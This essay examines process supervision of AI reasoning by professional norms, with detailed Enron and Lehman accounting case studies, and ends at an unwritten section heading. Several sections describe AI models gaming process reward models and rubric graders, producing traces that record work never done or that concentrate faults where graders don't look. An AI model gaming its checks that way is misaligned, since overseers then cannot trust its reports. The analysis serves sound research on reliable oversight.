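# Box-ticking compliance and the supervision of AI reasoning by professional and scientific norms

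## What norm-based supervision is, and what a passed check proves

Norm-based supervision trains or checks an AI system by having a human or machine grader assess whether the system's reasoning follows a method that a profession, scientific community or regulator has written down. These codified norms include clinical guidelines, accounting standards and the reporting rules for drug trials. The approach is most appealing where results come late or never, because nobody can wait to see whether the system was right. It also inherits the problem of box-ticking from the human institutions that wrote the norms. People can satisfy the wording of a standard, or produce paperwork showing that they did, without achieving what the standard is for.

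### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which generate text. By 2022 researchers had found that these models do better on many reasoning tasks when they write out intermediate steps. These steps are called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. If asked whether iron supplements would help a tired adult, a model might write a page-long trace of search terms, remarks on individual studies and second thoughts, followed by a one-line answer.

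A developer who wants to improve such a model has to decide whether to reward the final result (outcome supervision) or the steps leading to it (process supervision). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for both. For a question x and an answer y, the outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts y and 0 if not. The process reward is a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, in which r_t scores step t given the question and the earlier steps. Outcome rewards are easy to collect wherever a verifier exists, but they don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards give feedback at every step, but they are harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to hack, meaning that a model can raise the measured reward without achieving what the reward stands for. Because it would cost too much to have people read every step of a training run, developers usually train a second model,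 called a process reward model, to do the scoring. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that this scorer is a learned model and not a ground-truth check, so it can be biased, badly calibrated or open to gaming.

Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, so it can miss faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured this as "trace error", the share of a model's correct answers to school maths problems that contained at least one wrong step. A model trained only on whether its answers were right and a model trained to imitate human-written solutions got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace errors were 19.8% and 11.4%. The trace figures are noisy, and the ranges overlap depending on whether one annotator or both had to object to a step. Trace error can also be reduced without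 step labels. Reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on final answers brought it down to 5.5%.

### The case for judging the method

The best-known argument for process supervision is *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay from Ought, an organisation that was building an AI research assistant called Elicit. The essay starts by observing that people often trust a result because of how somebody arrived at it. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the deployment plan and its parts, even though they had no record of earlier Webb telescopes to rely on.

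The essay then gives two reasons to supervise the method. First, many tasks, such as forecasts over decades, policy choices and theoretical research, yield their results too late to train on or never yield them in a form anyone can score. Second, systems can game outcomes. Any measurable outcome is a proxy that doesn't fully distinguish what seems good from what is good. As systems get more capable, more of their optimisation goes into making the proxy look good, and if the easiest way to do that is to corrupt a sensor or an institution, some system will eventually do it. If supervisors never score the outcome, this incentive disappears.

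Ought illustrates the alternative with a literature review. Somebody wants to know whether to take iron supplements, and proceeds as follows:

1. Clarify the question: what kind of iron, which benefit, and what finding would decide the matter.
2. Search for candidate papers.
3. Ask of each paper whether it addresses the question in people similar to the reader, whether it is a randomised controlled trial (one that assigns treatment by chance) or a meta-analysis pooling such trials, and whether its risk of bias is acceptably low.
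4. Discard every paper that fails on any of these points.
5. If papers remain, synthesise them into an answer that explains the evidence.
6. If none remain, relax the question and search again.

The essay says this process is far from great, and medical researchers follow much longer written versions of it when they conduct systematic reviews. But it has what a supervisor needs, because each step makes sense on its own and a grader can check that step without knowing whether iron works.

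A year later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) made the idea popular. The team had people label about 800,000 steps, across 75,000 machine-written solutions to maths problems, as positive, negative or neutral. They trained a process reward model on the labels, scored each solution by the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct, and used the scores to pick the best of many sampled solutions. The picks were right on 78.2% of a 500-problem test set, well ahead of picks by an outcome-trained scorer. Because the two scorers had learned from different data, the team also ran a smaller experiment that used identical solutions and changed only the supervision, and process supervision again did better. They did not train the solution-writing model against the scorer, so the result concerns only how well a scorer sorts solutions that were not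 optimised to score highly. Scoring is much harder during training, when the model is being optimised against the scorer.

In its essay, Ought argued for systems built from separate components, each with a role that people understand, and its safety claim depends on that structure. Developers now score the steps in a single model's trace, which is a weaker safeguard because the written steps may not be what produced the answer. Later experiments on faithfulness examined this possibility directly.

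Readers of the essay raised objections at the time. One doubted that anyone running a process-based system would resist the pressure to tune the whole system for its outcome metric, and Ought itself conceded that end-to-end training had beaten more structured systems in vision and language. Another argued that a system of thousands of hand-specified lines may be harder to predict than one known to be optimised for a given outcome, so scarce human attention might be better used to specify the outcome. A third worried that nobody has laid out the right processes for models to follow, although such processes have been laid out for a fair number of fields.

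### Professions as endorsers

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) claims that its method has the advantage of training a model to produce reasoning "endorsed by humans", who in that project were data labellers. Relying on labellers does little harm in mathematics, where a competent stranger can check a step, but more in medicine or law. In those fields, a labeller's approval is about as good as the standard the labeller applies, and a developer who writes that standard is in effect assessing its own work.

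Written professional norms look like a better source of endorsement. They are public, so an outsider can read the guideline and contest the verdict. Practitioners have used them on real cases, often for decades, and revised them when they failed. No single AI developer sets them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the related, more general argument that a system should meet the normative criteria appropriate to its role rather than follow one individual's preferences. On this view, much existing training already works that way, since raters compare a model's outputs using criteria that suit the context rather than their personal preferences.

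A professional norm is not necessarily correct. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) used 24 professional and regulatory documents as its reference standard for honesty, autonomy and confidentiality, and warns that such norms can be contested, specific to a jurisdiction or internally inconsistent. Professions differ even on honesty. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information when disclosure would seriously harm the patient, while a lawyer owes candour to the court before the client. The study tested 12 models on 107 scenarios, and a panel of three language models judged that the recommended action matched the professional reference 95.9% of the time on average. The models justified their advice by the relevant professional framework in only 25.6% to 76.9% of cases, depending on the model. A developer could presumably raise that second figure by rewarding citations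 of the framework, but this would not necessarily improve the advice.

Norm-based supervision is already in use in medical AI research. *FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turned the five stages of evidence-based medicine (ask, acquire, appraise, apply, assess) into a rubric, a list of written criteria. Clinicians helped design the rubric, which had 15 items after refinement. A judge model marks each step of a trace against the relevant items, and the reward combines these marks with the correctness of the answer. Over seven medical benchmarks, the trained models averaged 5.8 percentage points more correct answers than models trained on outcomes alone, which is real evidence for the approach. The team concedes that a model may learn to satisfy the rubric while still making some unsupported claims.

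In *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) treat a guideline as a set of decision paths, each a sequence of conditions and actions leading towards a clinical decision. A model they fine-tuned on correct answers scored 78.0 for accuracy and 53.1 for guideline adherence. When they added annotated guideline paths to the training, adherence rose to 71.3 but accuracy fell to 64.0. They attribute this partly to what they call the path–answer gap, meaning that a valid path can end in a test or an eligibility criterion, which is not yet the answer for the patient. Another reason is that several paths may be valid where the training data show only one.

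Their remedy compares the model's path with several candidate paths and credits the model's path only when the final answer is right. This raised both scores, to 82.5 and 73.5. But the remedy requires an answer key, and the tasks Ought cared about don't have one.

### Four things that can come apart

"The model followed the method" runs together several claims. It helps to separate them, using the iron question:

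- the purpose, which is an answer that is true for this reader and that the evidence supports
- the written norm, which is the six-step procedure
- the evidence that the model followed it, which is the trace, with its list of studies and an entry such as "randomised: yes; risk of bias: low"
- the grader's verdict, which is a pass or a score

Box-ticking compliance occurs when a check passes although at least two of these don't match. The purpose and the norm don't match when the reviewer carries out every step and the answer is still bad. Step 6 makes this possible because it lets the reviewer relax the question whenever no study survives, with no limit on how often. The reviewer can therefore keep searching until a study with the desired result is included. Companies such as Enron and Lehman Brothers exploited accounting rules in a roughly similar way.

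The trace is false evidence that the norm was followed when it records work that never happened, such as rating a trial at low risk of bias when the model did not open its methods section. Hospital staff do the same when they tick a surgical checklist for a check nobody made. The verdict can also be wrong about the evidence, because a grader may pass a trace that lacks what the norm requires, perhaps because it has a heading called "Risk of bias" with nothing useful underneath. Bhatt and Zitnik's reward for guideline paths measures word overlap with the candidate paths. They note that it can miss a clinically equivalent path described in different terms. It seems just as likely to credit a path that uses the right vocabulary but makes no clinical sense.

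Box-ticking compliance differs from open rule-breaking and honest error. In open rule-breaking, the breach is visible in the trace. For example, the model includes an uncontrolled study and acknowledges in its summary that the study had no controls, so any attentive grader fails the work. In honest error, the model does the screening but misreads a table. The grader may still wrongly pass the work, but the error is unrelated to the check.

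We usually distinguish honest error from box-ticking in people by their intent, but that criterion is hard to apply to a language model. The location of the faults is a more usable test. Honest errors should occur about as often in the parts a grader inspects closely as in the parts it skims. If the faults are concentrated where the grader doesn't look, some process has been selecting for work that passes the check.

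### What a pass proves

Suppose a model produces 100 literature reviews, 90 of them sound, and a grader passes 99% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. On average, it passes 89.1 sound reviews and 3 unsound ones, so about 96.7% of the reviews that pass are sound, compared with 90% of all the reviews. Using only reviews that pass therefore reduces the risk of relying on an unsound one by about two thirds, from 10% to about 3.3%.

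Now suppose that training rewards passes, and the model's unsound reviews start to pass 99% of the time too. Out of every 100 reviews, the grader passes 89.1 sound ones and 9.9 unsound ones. Sound reviews make up 90% of these passes, the same share as before the check.

The general form is a likelihood ratio, the probability that a sound trace passes divided by the probability that an unsound one does:

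odds that a passed trace is sound = odds before the check × P(pass | sound) / P(pass | unsound)

In the example, the prior odds are 90 to 10, or 9. With the original grader, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.30 = 3.3, which raises the odds to 29.7, a probability of 96.7%. After training, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.99 = 1, so the odds stay at 9. The formula doesn't include the strictness of the norm or the prestige of the body that issued it. These matter only to the extent that they make it harder for unsound work to pass than for sound work.

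The pass rate is no help in spotting the change:

| Situation | Sound reviews in 100 | Passes in 100 | Share of passes that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 92.1 | 96.7% |
| Unsound reviews pass as often as sound ones | 90 | 99 | 90% |
| Every review has become sound | 100 | 99 | 100% |

A developer watching the pass rate climb from 92% to 99% cannot tell the bad outcome from the ideal one. A failed check also becomes weaker evidence that a review is unsound. Before training, 89% of failed reviews (7 of every 7.9) were unsound, but in the bad case only one in ten is.

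How much a pass proves depends heavily on the share of reviews that are sound before the check. If only half are sound, 76.7% of those that pass the original grader are sound, and that share falls to 50% once the grader's ratio reaches 1. The ratio can also fall below 1, because a norm that recognises only one of several valid paths will fail some good work. If 70% of sound reviews pass and 99% of polished unsound ones do, the share of sound reviews drops from 90% before the check to about 86% among those that pass, so a pass is mild evidence against the review.

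While refining their rubric, Zhang and colleagues deleted any criterion that their judge marked as met more than 95% or less than 5% of the time, because a criterion that gives nearly every trace the same result does little to distinguish them. This filter is sensible, but it checks only whether a criterion's results vary between traces, not whether they depend on the soundness of the reasoning. The researchers also ran it on 300 traces from a teacher model that had never been rewarded for satisfying the rubric.

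### Why effort moves to what the check can see

The jump from 30% to 99% is an assumption in the example, but there are general reasons to expect a rise. According to Goodhart's law, when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) worked out one mechanism behind this precisely in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

Their example is a builder remodelling a house. The builder puts attention t₁ into things the owner cannot measure, such as care over detail, and t₂ into something the owner can measure, such as finishing on time. How burdensome the builder finds the work depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂. The owner pays a fixed sum β plus a bonus α times measured performance. The two economists also assume that the builder will work up to some level without any bonus, and that a job done with no care is worth nothing to the owner, even if it is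 finished on time.

If α is above zero, every hour moved from care to punctuality earns the builder money and takes no extra effort, so t₁ falls to zero and the job is worthless. If α is zero, the builder has no reason to prefer either use of the time and will follow the owner's instructions. So the best contract of this kind pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even though punctuality is measurable and the owner wants it. Holmstrom and Milgrom connect this to the dispute over paying teachers by test scores, where critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to teach the narrow skills in the exam.

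For a literature review, the check measures whether the trace visibly follows the procedure, not whether the model actually weighed the studies. The analogy with a builder is loose in one respect, because a builder's hours are limited and a model in training has no obvious equivalent, but the incentive is similar. Training like that used by Zhang and colleagues samples several attempts at the same question and strengthens those that score above the others, so it doesn't reinforce careful reading that adds nothing to the score. Taken literally, the fixed-wage result implies that a developer should keep the norm as a check and leave it out of the reward. That protects the likelihood ratio but gives up the training signal that made process supervision attractive.

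## Arranging transactions to fit the wording of accounting rules

Company accounts offer some of the best-documented cases of people meeting the wording of a norm while defeating its purpose, because a large bankruptcy gives investigators access to emails and working papers that outsiders do not normally see. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, examined how the energy company Enron dealt with partnerships that its own finance staff ran. All three were Enron directors, but two had joined the board only after the scandal broke. Valukas (2010), in *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner*, did a similar investigation of the investment bank Lehman Brothers for its bankruptcy court. In both cases, the accounting norms were basically meant to let investors see what the company owed and what it stood to lose.

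### Enron and the 3% rule

In the late 1990s Enron grew by buying and building assets, such as power plants, that would take years to pay for themselves. Borrowing more would have put its credit rating at risk, which its energy trading business depended on, and issuing shares would have diluted earnings per share. Enron therefore looked for outside investors in separate entities that could borrow in their own names. Enron could keep an entity's debts off its balance sheet as long as it didn't have to consolidate the entity, which meant adding the entity's assets and debts to its own.

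Many of these were special purpose entities (SPEs), a loose term for a company, partnership or trust with a narrow, contractually limited job. Accountants started from the presumption that the sponsor should consolidate an SPE. The sponsor could leave it off only if two conditions held:

- An owner independent of the sponsor made a substantive equity investment that stayed at risk throughout the deal. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, treated 3% of the entity's total capital as the minimum.
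- That independent owner controlled the SPE.

Money did not count as at risk if somebody had guaranteed its return. The SEC staff also held that the right level of equity depended on the circumstances, so meeting the 3% minimum did not guarantee approval. An SPE with $100 million of assets could meet that minimum with only $3 million from an outsider, and the sponsor could guarantee the bank loans that paid for much of the rest. The sponsor would then carry most of the risk of an entity that its accounts treated as somebody else's.

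### Chewco's missing equity

In 1993 Enron and CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, set up a $500 million partnership called JEDI. They controlled it jointly, so Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger partnership and agreed to buy out its share of JEDI for $383 million. Without a new partner, Enron would have had to bring JEDI onto its balance sheet. Enron's finance group, under Andrew Fastow, created Chewco to be that partner and put Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who reported to Fastow, in charge.

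Enron and Kopper failed to find outside investors. Chewco initially relied on bank loans that Enron guaranteed, and the Enron staff involved understood that this version broke the rules. They intended to repair it by the end of the year. The replacement, which closed on 30 December 1997, had three sources of money:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays Bank, guaranteed by Enron | $240 million |
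| Advance from JEDI itself | $132 million |
| Equity from Chewco's partners | $11.5 million |

The equity was almost exactly 3% of the total, but only about $125,000 of it came from Kopper. Barclays supplied the other $11.4 million by lending it to Chewco's limited partner and to the company that owned that partner. In the paperwork, these loans were called "certificates" and "funding agreements", and the borrowers paid "yield" instead of interest. This wording was meant to let Barclays treat the money as a loan while Enron and Chewco treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues note that this practice was not unusual in SPE financing at the time.

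Chewco failed because of the collateral. Barclays required $6.6 million in cash to be held at closing in reserve accounts pledged to it, and JEDI provided the cash from the proceeds of an asset sale. Even if the Barclays money counted as equity, only about $4.9 million of the $11.5 million was at risk, or 1.3% of Chewco's capital. If it didn't count, the only equity was $125,000, about 0.03%, from Kopper, who worked for Enron.

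The parties dealt with the control condition on paper too. Kopper had run Chewco outright, so they turned it into a limited partnership, placed modest limits on the general partner (which he still managed) and moved his interest in the limited partner to William Dodson. Dodson was Kopper's domestic partner, which was common knowledge among Enron's finance staff by 2002. Powers and colleagues thought these changes might have been enough, because the test for control was subjective, but Chewco clearly failed the numerical condition.

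Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not look closely at Chewco until the autumn of 2001. They concluded that it should have been on Enron's balance sheet from the start, along with JEDI. The correction added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt in each year from 1997 to 2000, and cut its reported 1999 net income of $893 million by $153 million.

Relabeling a payment could also move income from one year to another. In March 1998 Enron and Chewco amended the JEDI agreement to make 80% of Enron's annual management fee a "required payment", without changing the amount due to Enron. A company can count a management fee as income only as it does the managing, but Enron treated the required payment as already earned and immediately booked $25.7 million for payments running to 2003. Powers and colleagues doubted that this was right, since Enron had yet to do most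 of the managing.

### Hedging with Enron's own shares

By May 1999, Enron's $10 million investment in the internet provider Rhythms NetConnections was worth about $300 million. Enron had agreed not to sell before the end of the year, and it had to report every change in the investment's market value as a gain or loss on its income statement. A company would normally hedge this risk by paying a solvent outsider to bear the loss if the share price fell. But a commercial hedge would have been virtually impossible or prohibitively expensive for such a large holding in a stock so hard to trade.

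Fastow set up a partnership called LJM1, with $15 million from two outside investors, to provide something that looked like a hedge:

1. Enron transferred 3.4 million of its own shares to LJM1 in exchange for a $64 million note. The shares were worth $276 million at the market price, but most carried a four-year restriction on sale, for which the parties discounted them by $108 million.
2. LJM1 put 1.6 million of the shares and $3.75 million in cash into a new SPE called Swap Sub.
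3. Swap Sub gave Enron the right to sell it 5.4 million Rhythms shares at $56 each in June 2004.

If Rhythms' share price fell, this right became more valuable, and Enron could report the gain against its loss on Rhythms. But Swap Sub had little to pay with except Enron shares. If Rhythms had fallen to zero, Swap Sub would have owed $302 million, while its holdings were worth about $134 million even with the Enron shares valued at full market price. It would therefore have been unable to pay Enron in full once Rhythms dropped below about $31, or sooner if Enron's shares had also fallen. Powers and colleagues call this an "accounting" hedge because it changed the reported figures but left the economic risk with Enron.

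Swap Sub also had trouble meeting the 3% rule from its first day. It owed Enron an option valued at $104 million and had assets of about $84 million, so its equity was roughly minus $20 million. Without the discount for the sale restriction on its assets, it would have had a surplus of about $30 million, which shows how much the test could depend on one valuation. Andersen accepted Swap Sub as properly capitalised in 1999 but reversed that judgement in October 2001. Andersen's chief executive told Congress that the valuations had been complex and that the original judgement was wrong.

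In 2000 Enron repeated the idea on a larger scale with four SPEs called the Raptors. A second Fastow partnership, LJM2, supplied their outside equity, and most of the remaining capital was Enron stock or contracts to deliver it. In the second half of 2000 the Raptors accounted for $532 million of Enron's $650 million in pre-tax earnings. Then the investments the Raptors were supposed to protect fell at the same time as Enron's shares, and two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed. In March 2001 Enron avoided a charge of more than $500 million by transferring to the Raptors over $800 million of contracts to receive Enron stock. It closed the Raptors that September, announced a $544 million after-tax charge in October and filed for bankruptcy in December.

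The record on the SPE rules is mixed:

| Structure | Who supplied the outside equity | Did it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Chewco | Barclays and Kopper, with $6.6 million covered by cash | No, as Enron and Andersen accepted in 2001 |
| Swap Sub | LJM1 | No, as Enron and Andersen accepted in 2001 |
| LJM1 and LJM2 themselves | Outside limited partners | Unclear, because Fastow managed both and the control test was subjective |
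| The Raptors | LJM2 | Enron's 2001 restatement did not reverse their off-balance-sheet status |

The committee's accounting advisers considered the Raptors' accounting improper. Using a company's own stock to produce income raises separate problems, since a company generally can't count a rise in its own shares as profit. But an outsider's 3% would not have made any of these arrangements a real hedge.

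The LJM partnerships also bought assets that Enron wanted off its books. Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, Enron sold them interests in seven assets. After the reporting periods closed, it bought five of these back, some within months, and the partnerships made a profit every time, even where the asset seemed to have lost value. Powers and colleagues found some evidence that Enron had promised in advance to protect the partnerships from loss in three of these deals, which would mean that those deals were not real sales.

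### What Enron's advisers approved

Andersen helped design many of the structures that it then audited. It billed Enron $5.7 million for advice on the Chewco and LJM transactions, on top of its regular audit fees. When the Raptor deal came before the board's finance committee in May 2000, the directors heard that it carried a risk of "accounting scrutiny" and that Andersen was "comfortable" with it. In February 2001, an internal Andersen email raised concerns about how Enron disclosed its dealings with the partnerships. A week later, the partner in charge told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the required disclosures for adequacy and would give a clean opinion.

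In Chewco's case, the advisers' knowledge appears to have been split between firms. The law firm Vinson & Elkins drafted the letter agreement that put the cash collateral into the reserve accounts, which invalidated the accounting treatment. The committee did not fault the law firm over the accounting, which was not its job. Andersen approved the treatment, apparently without having seen the letter. Its chief executive testified that the firm knew in 1997 that $11.4 million had come from a large financial institution but did not know about the collateral. Powers and colleagues could not determine whether Andersen should have found the letter. Andersen's papers show that it had traced the larger payment from which the collateral came.

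A third firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers, gave an opinion that the Rhythms exchange was financially fair to Enron. A fair price does not show that a hedge transfers risk, but a board reading quickly could easily have taken the opinion as reassurance that this one did.

Andersen rejected the committee's account. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes C.E. Andrews, an Andersen managing partner, calling the work "nothing more than a self-review" meant to protect the company's leadership by shifting blame. He had some grounds for suspicion, because Winokur had chaired the finance committee during the deals, although he took no part in judging the board. The investigators also lacked interviews with Fastow, Kopper and Andersen's staff on most of the important points, so their findings about motive are tentative. But Andersen had itself concluded that Chewco and Swap Sub failed the 3%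 rule, so that finding doesn't depend on the committee's impartiality.

### How Lehman turned a loan into a sale

A repurchase agreement, or repo, is a short-term loan backed by securities. A bank hands over bonds, receives cash and agrees to buy the bonds back a few days later for the same amount plus interest. The bonds are usually worth slightly more than the cash, and the difference is called the haircut. For the government bonds that Lehman used, the haircut was typically about 2%. The bank records the deal as borrowing, so the bonds stay on its balance sheet, the cash adds to its assets, and the duty to repay adds to its liabilities.

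In 2001 Lehman began using a variant it called Repo 105, in which it handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash. (A later version, for shares, normally required $108, and the totals below include both.) It used the same contracts and kinds of collateral as its ordinary repos, with largely the same counterparties, who generally hadn't asked for the extra 5%. Lehman could have raised the money more cheaply through an ordinary repo, but it offered the extra collateral because of a sentence in an accounting standard.

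The standard was SFAS 140, issued by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules. It allowed a company to report a transfer of securities as a sale only if it had given up control of them. This meant that the securities had to be beyond the reach of the company's creditors, even in bankruptcy, the recipient had to be free to pledge or exchange them, and the company could not keep effective control through an agreement to buy them back.

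A repo is an agreement to buy securities back, but not every repo failed that last condition. Under the FASB's guidance, the agreement preserved the company's control of the securities only if the company could be sure of getting them back. It had to hold enough cash or other collateral to cover "substantially all" of the cost of identical replacements if the other side failed to return the originals. The FASB called for judgement in applying this phrase, but gave 98% as an example that was clearly enough and added that other arrangements would typically fall well outside it.

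Lehman reasoned that in an ordinary repo with a 2% haircut, it held about $98 of cash for every $100 of bonds, enough to buy nearly all of the replacements. In a Repo 105 it held $100 for every $105 of bonds, or 95.2%, so Lehman concluded that it could not fund substantially all of the replacements, had lost effective control, and could report a sale. The cash held in the two transactions differed by less than three percentage points of the bonds' value. The FASB had called for judgement, but Lehman's accounting manual applied a bright-line rule with a threshold of 105% for bonds.

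This is hard to reconcile with the economics. Lehman still had to buy the bonds back and still received the interest on them. Because it had handed over more collateral for the same cash, it had, if anything, a stronger reason to want them back. Yet its accounts showed a derivative worth $5, the right to buy back $105 of bonds for $100, and no debt for the $100.

### The opinion from London

Whether a company's creditors can still reach securities it has transferred is a legal question, so auditors usually want a lawyer's opinion that the transfer is a "true sale". Lehman could not get this opinion from a US law firm, but Linklaters in London gave it one under English law in 2001 and updated it in 2004 and 2006.

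Linklaters addressed its 2006 opinion letter to Lehman's London subsidiary, for that company's sole benefit, and allowed Lehman to give its auditors a copy. The lawyers did not discuss SFAS 140 or US accounting principles in it. To bring US securities within the opinion, Lehman's US companies first moved them to the London subsidiary through an internal repo with no haircut. The subsidiary then carried out the Repo 105 with a European counterparty, and afterwards the securities returned the same way. Ed Grieb, a former global financial controller of Lehman, knew that no US opinion was available and that US securities were moving to London for this purpose. He told Valukas that he had never linked the two facts.

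Nothing in this account suggests that Linklaters got English law wrong, but its opinion proved little about Lehman's accounts. A bank could have obtained the same opinion on the same contract whether it used repos to fund its trading or to hide debt, so the letter did not help distinguish the two. Similarly, a grader that scores each step of a reasoning trace separately could miss a fault in why the steps were put together.

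### Quarter-ends

Until about mid-2007, Lehman generally kept its use of Repo 105 at or below $25 billion. Then investors and analysts began to worry about how much investment banks had borrowed relative to their capital, and Lehman's management pressed its divisions to shrink their balance sheets. Much of what Lehman wanted to sell was commercial property, mortgages and corporate loans, which it couldn't sell without large losses. Low sale prices would also have cast doubt on the values Lehman reported for the assets it kept. An internal paper from February 2007 had already proposed using more Repo 105 to avoid such sales without harming the leverage ratios.

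Lehman used liquid securities for this, because it could not find willing counterparties for the hard-to-sell assets. It removed the securities from its balance sheet, usually for seven to ten days around the end of a quarter, and used the cash to pay off other debts. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed again, repaid the cash and took the securities back. In May 2008, ten days before the quarter closed, a manager asked whether the European bond business would meet its balance-sheet target and was told that it was very close, and "anything that moves is getting 105'd."

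Lehman's own rules limited how far its use of Repo 105 could rise at month-end. Use during the month was supposed to stay at about 80% or more of the month-end figure, and the month-end figure was not to exceed 120% of the daily average. Grieb said these limits were meant to ensure that the transactions had a legitimate business purpose. Valukas was unconvinced. He reasoned that if the transactions made business sense, Lehman had no reason to limit them except to keep a quarter-end spike from attracting attention. Lehman broke the rules anyway, and in the first half of 2008 its use of Repo 105 reached about double its overall cap of $25 billion.

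### The effect on leverage

Lehman wanted to improve its net leverage ratio, which is net assets divided by tangible equity capital. Net assets exclude items such as securities that the bank holds as collateral for loans it has made. Valukas shows the effect with a simplified balance sheet. It has $27 billion of equity and $800 billion of total assets, of which $350 billion do not count toward net assets.

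| Stage | Total assets | Net leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before any transaction | $800 billion | 16.7 |
| After $50 billion of ordinary repos | $850 billion | 18.5 |
| After using that cash to repay other debt | $800 billion | 16.7 |
| After $50 billion of Repo 105 instead | $800 billion | 16.7 |
| After using the Repo 105 cash to repay other debt | $750 billion | 14.8 |

The Repo 105 transaction alone does not change the leverage ratio, because cash replaces bonds. The ratio falls when the bank uses the cash to repay a debt shown in its accounts. The bank still owes the money it raised through Repo 105, but its accounts leave out that debt. The ratio falls by the amount of Repo 105 divided by equity, here 50 / 27, or about 1.9.

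Lehman's actual figures were similar:

| End of quarter | Repo 105 | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 | 1.9 |
| May 2008 | $50.38 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 | 1.8 |

There is a reasonable case that Lehman's use of Repo 105 was too small to matter. In the simplified example, $50 billion is only about 6% of total assets. The securities involved were among the safest that Lehman owned, so investors would have learned nothing about its property holdings from full disclosure. Repo 105 also produced little of the fall in leverage. The reported ratio fell by 4.0 between November 2007 and May 2008, and it would have fallen by 3.9 without Repo 105.

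But investors and rating agencies looked at the level as well as the trend, and Repo 105 lowered the level by 1.7 to 1.9 points at each of the three dates. Dividing the difference by the reported ratio shows that the missing securities were equal to about 11%, 12% and 15% of reported net assets. The auditor, Ernst & Young, had recorded in a paper on when to reopen or adjust a closed balance sheet that an item was usually material if it moved net leverage by 0.1, typically about $1.8 billion. Repo 105 moved the ratio by 17 to 19 times that 0.1 threshold.

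Lehman also had a financial reason to protect its credit rating. According to a June 2008 email, a one-notch downgrade would have required $1.7 billion in extra collateral, and a two-notch downgrade $3.4 billion. Rating agencies, regulators and Lehman's directors all told Valukas that they would have wanted to know about Repo 105. Their statements are weaker evidence than the auditor's threshold, which predates the collapse, because people who have missed something have an incentive to say this afterwards. None of this shows that Repo 105 caused Lehman's failure, but Lehman's managers were paying extra to use it, which makes it hard to call immaterial.

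### What happened to the accounts and the auditor

Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with SFAS 140. He concluded that this did not affect the main legal question, because Lehman's financial reports could be materially misleading either way. Lehman never disclosed the practice, and the notes to its accounts described its repos as financings even though it was treating tens of billions of dollars of them as sales. Martin Kelly, a former controller, said that even a careful reader of the company's filings would not have discovered Repo 105. He had warned two successive chief financial officers that its lack of economic substance could damage Lehman's reputation if the practice became public.

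Valukas thought Lehman should have told investors about its obligation to repurchase the securities, even if accounting rules did not require it to record a liability. He found "colorable" claims, meaning ones with enough evidence to put before a court, against the former chief executive, Richard Fuld, and three former chief financial officers for breach of duty. He found another against Ernst & Young for professional negligence. The firm had been comfortable with the Repo 105 accounting policy, and its staff had reviewed the value of the resulting derivatives in 2008. The negligence claim was that the firm did not challenge misleading reports or alert the audit committee to problems, including the allegations of a Lehman employee, Matthew Lee.

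The main claims against Ernst & Young never went to trial. The firm agreed to pay $99 million to settle a class action by Lehman investors, and in 2015 it paid $10 million to settle a suit by New York's attorney general, with no finding of wrongdoing.

In 2011 the FASB removed from the standard the test of whether a company holds enough cash or collateral to buy replacement securities. A company that agrees to buy back the same or substantially the same securities at a fixed price before they mature is now treated as keeping effective control of them, whatever the haircut, so a Repo 105 would appear in the accounts as a loan.

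### Were these simply breaches?

Someone who favours written rules could object that these cases don't count against such rules, because Enron and Lehman broke them and their auditors failed to stop them. On this view, the remedy is better enforcement.

This is largely right for Chewco. The entity had less than half the required equity at risk, and once Enron and Andersen looked at it closely, applying the 3% rule gave the correct answer. Swap Sub is similar. Powers and colleagues observe that Enron could have kept some assets and debts off its balance sheet if it had followed the rules. In both cases, the evidence of compliance was false or the judgment of compliance was wrong, and a competent check of the reserve accounts or the valuations would have caught the problem.

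Even proper compliance would have given investors little information about Enron's exposure. Suppose Kopper had found a real outsider to put $11.5 million at risk and take control of Chewco, and that 3% was enough in the circumstances. Enron would still have guaranteed the $240 million loan, but it could have left off its balance sheet the $711 million of debt that it later had to add for 1997. The compliant version would have differed from the breach by a few million dollars of somebody else's money. Enron's staff were also aiming for the minimum, so there was no margin for error. A handwritten note, apparently by Ben Glisan, who handled the accounting, lists "minimization of 3rd party capital" among the deal's unique features.

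The enforcement argument also applies to part of the Lehman case, because Lehman misdescribed its own accounts when it described its repos as loans but booked some of them as sales. Stricter enforcement of the disclosure rules would have exposed Repo 105, but it would not necessarily have stopped Lehman from reporting the loans as sales. On a plausible reading of SFAS 140, an auditor who applied the standard correctly would have had to accept that treatment. The FASB ended it by rewriting the test.

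## Whether general principles resist evasion better than precise rules

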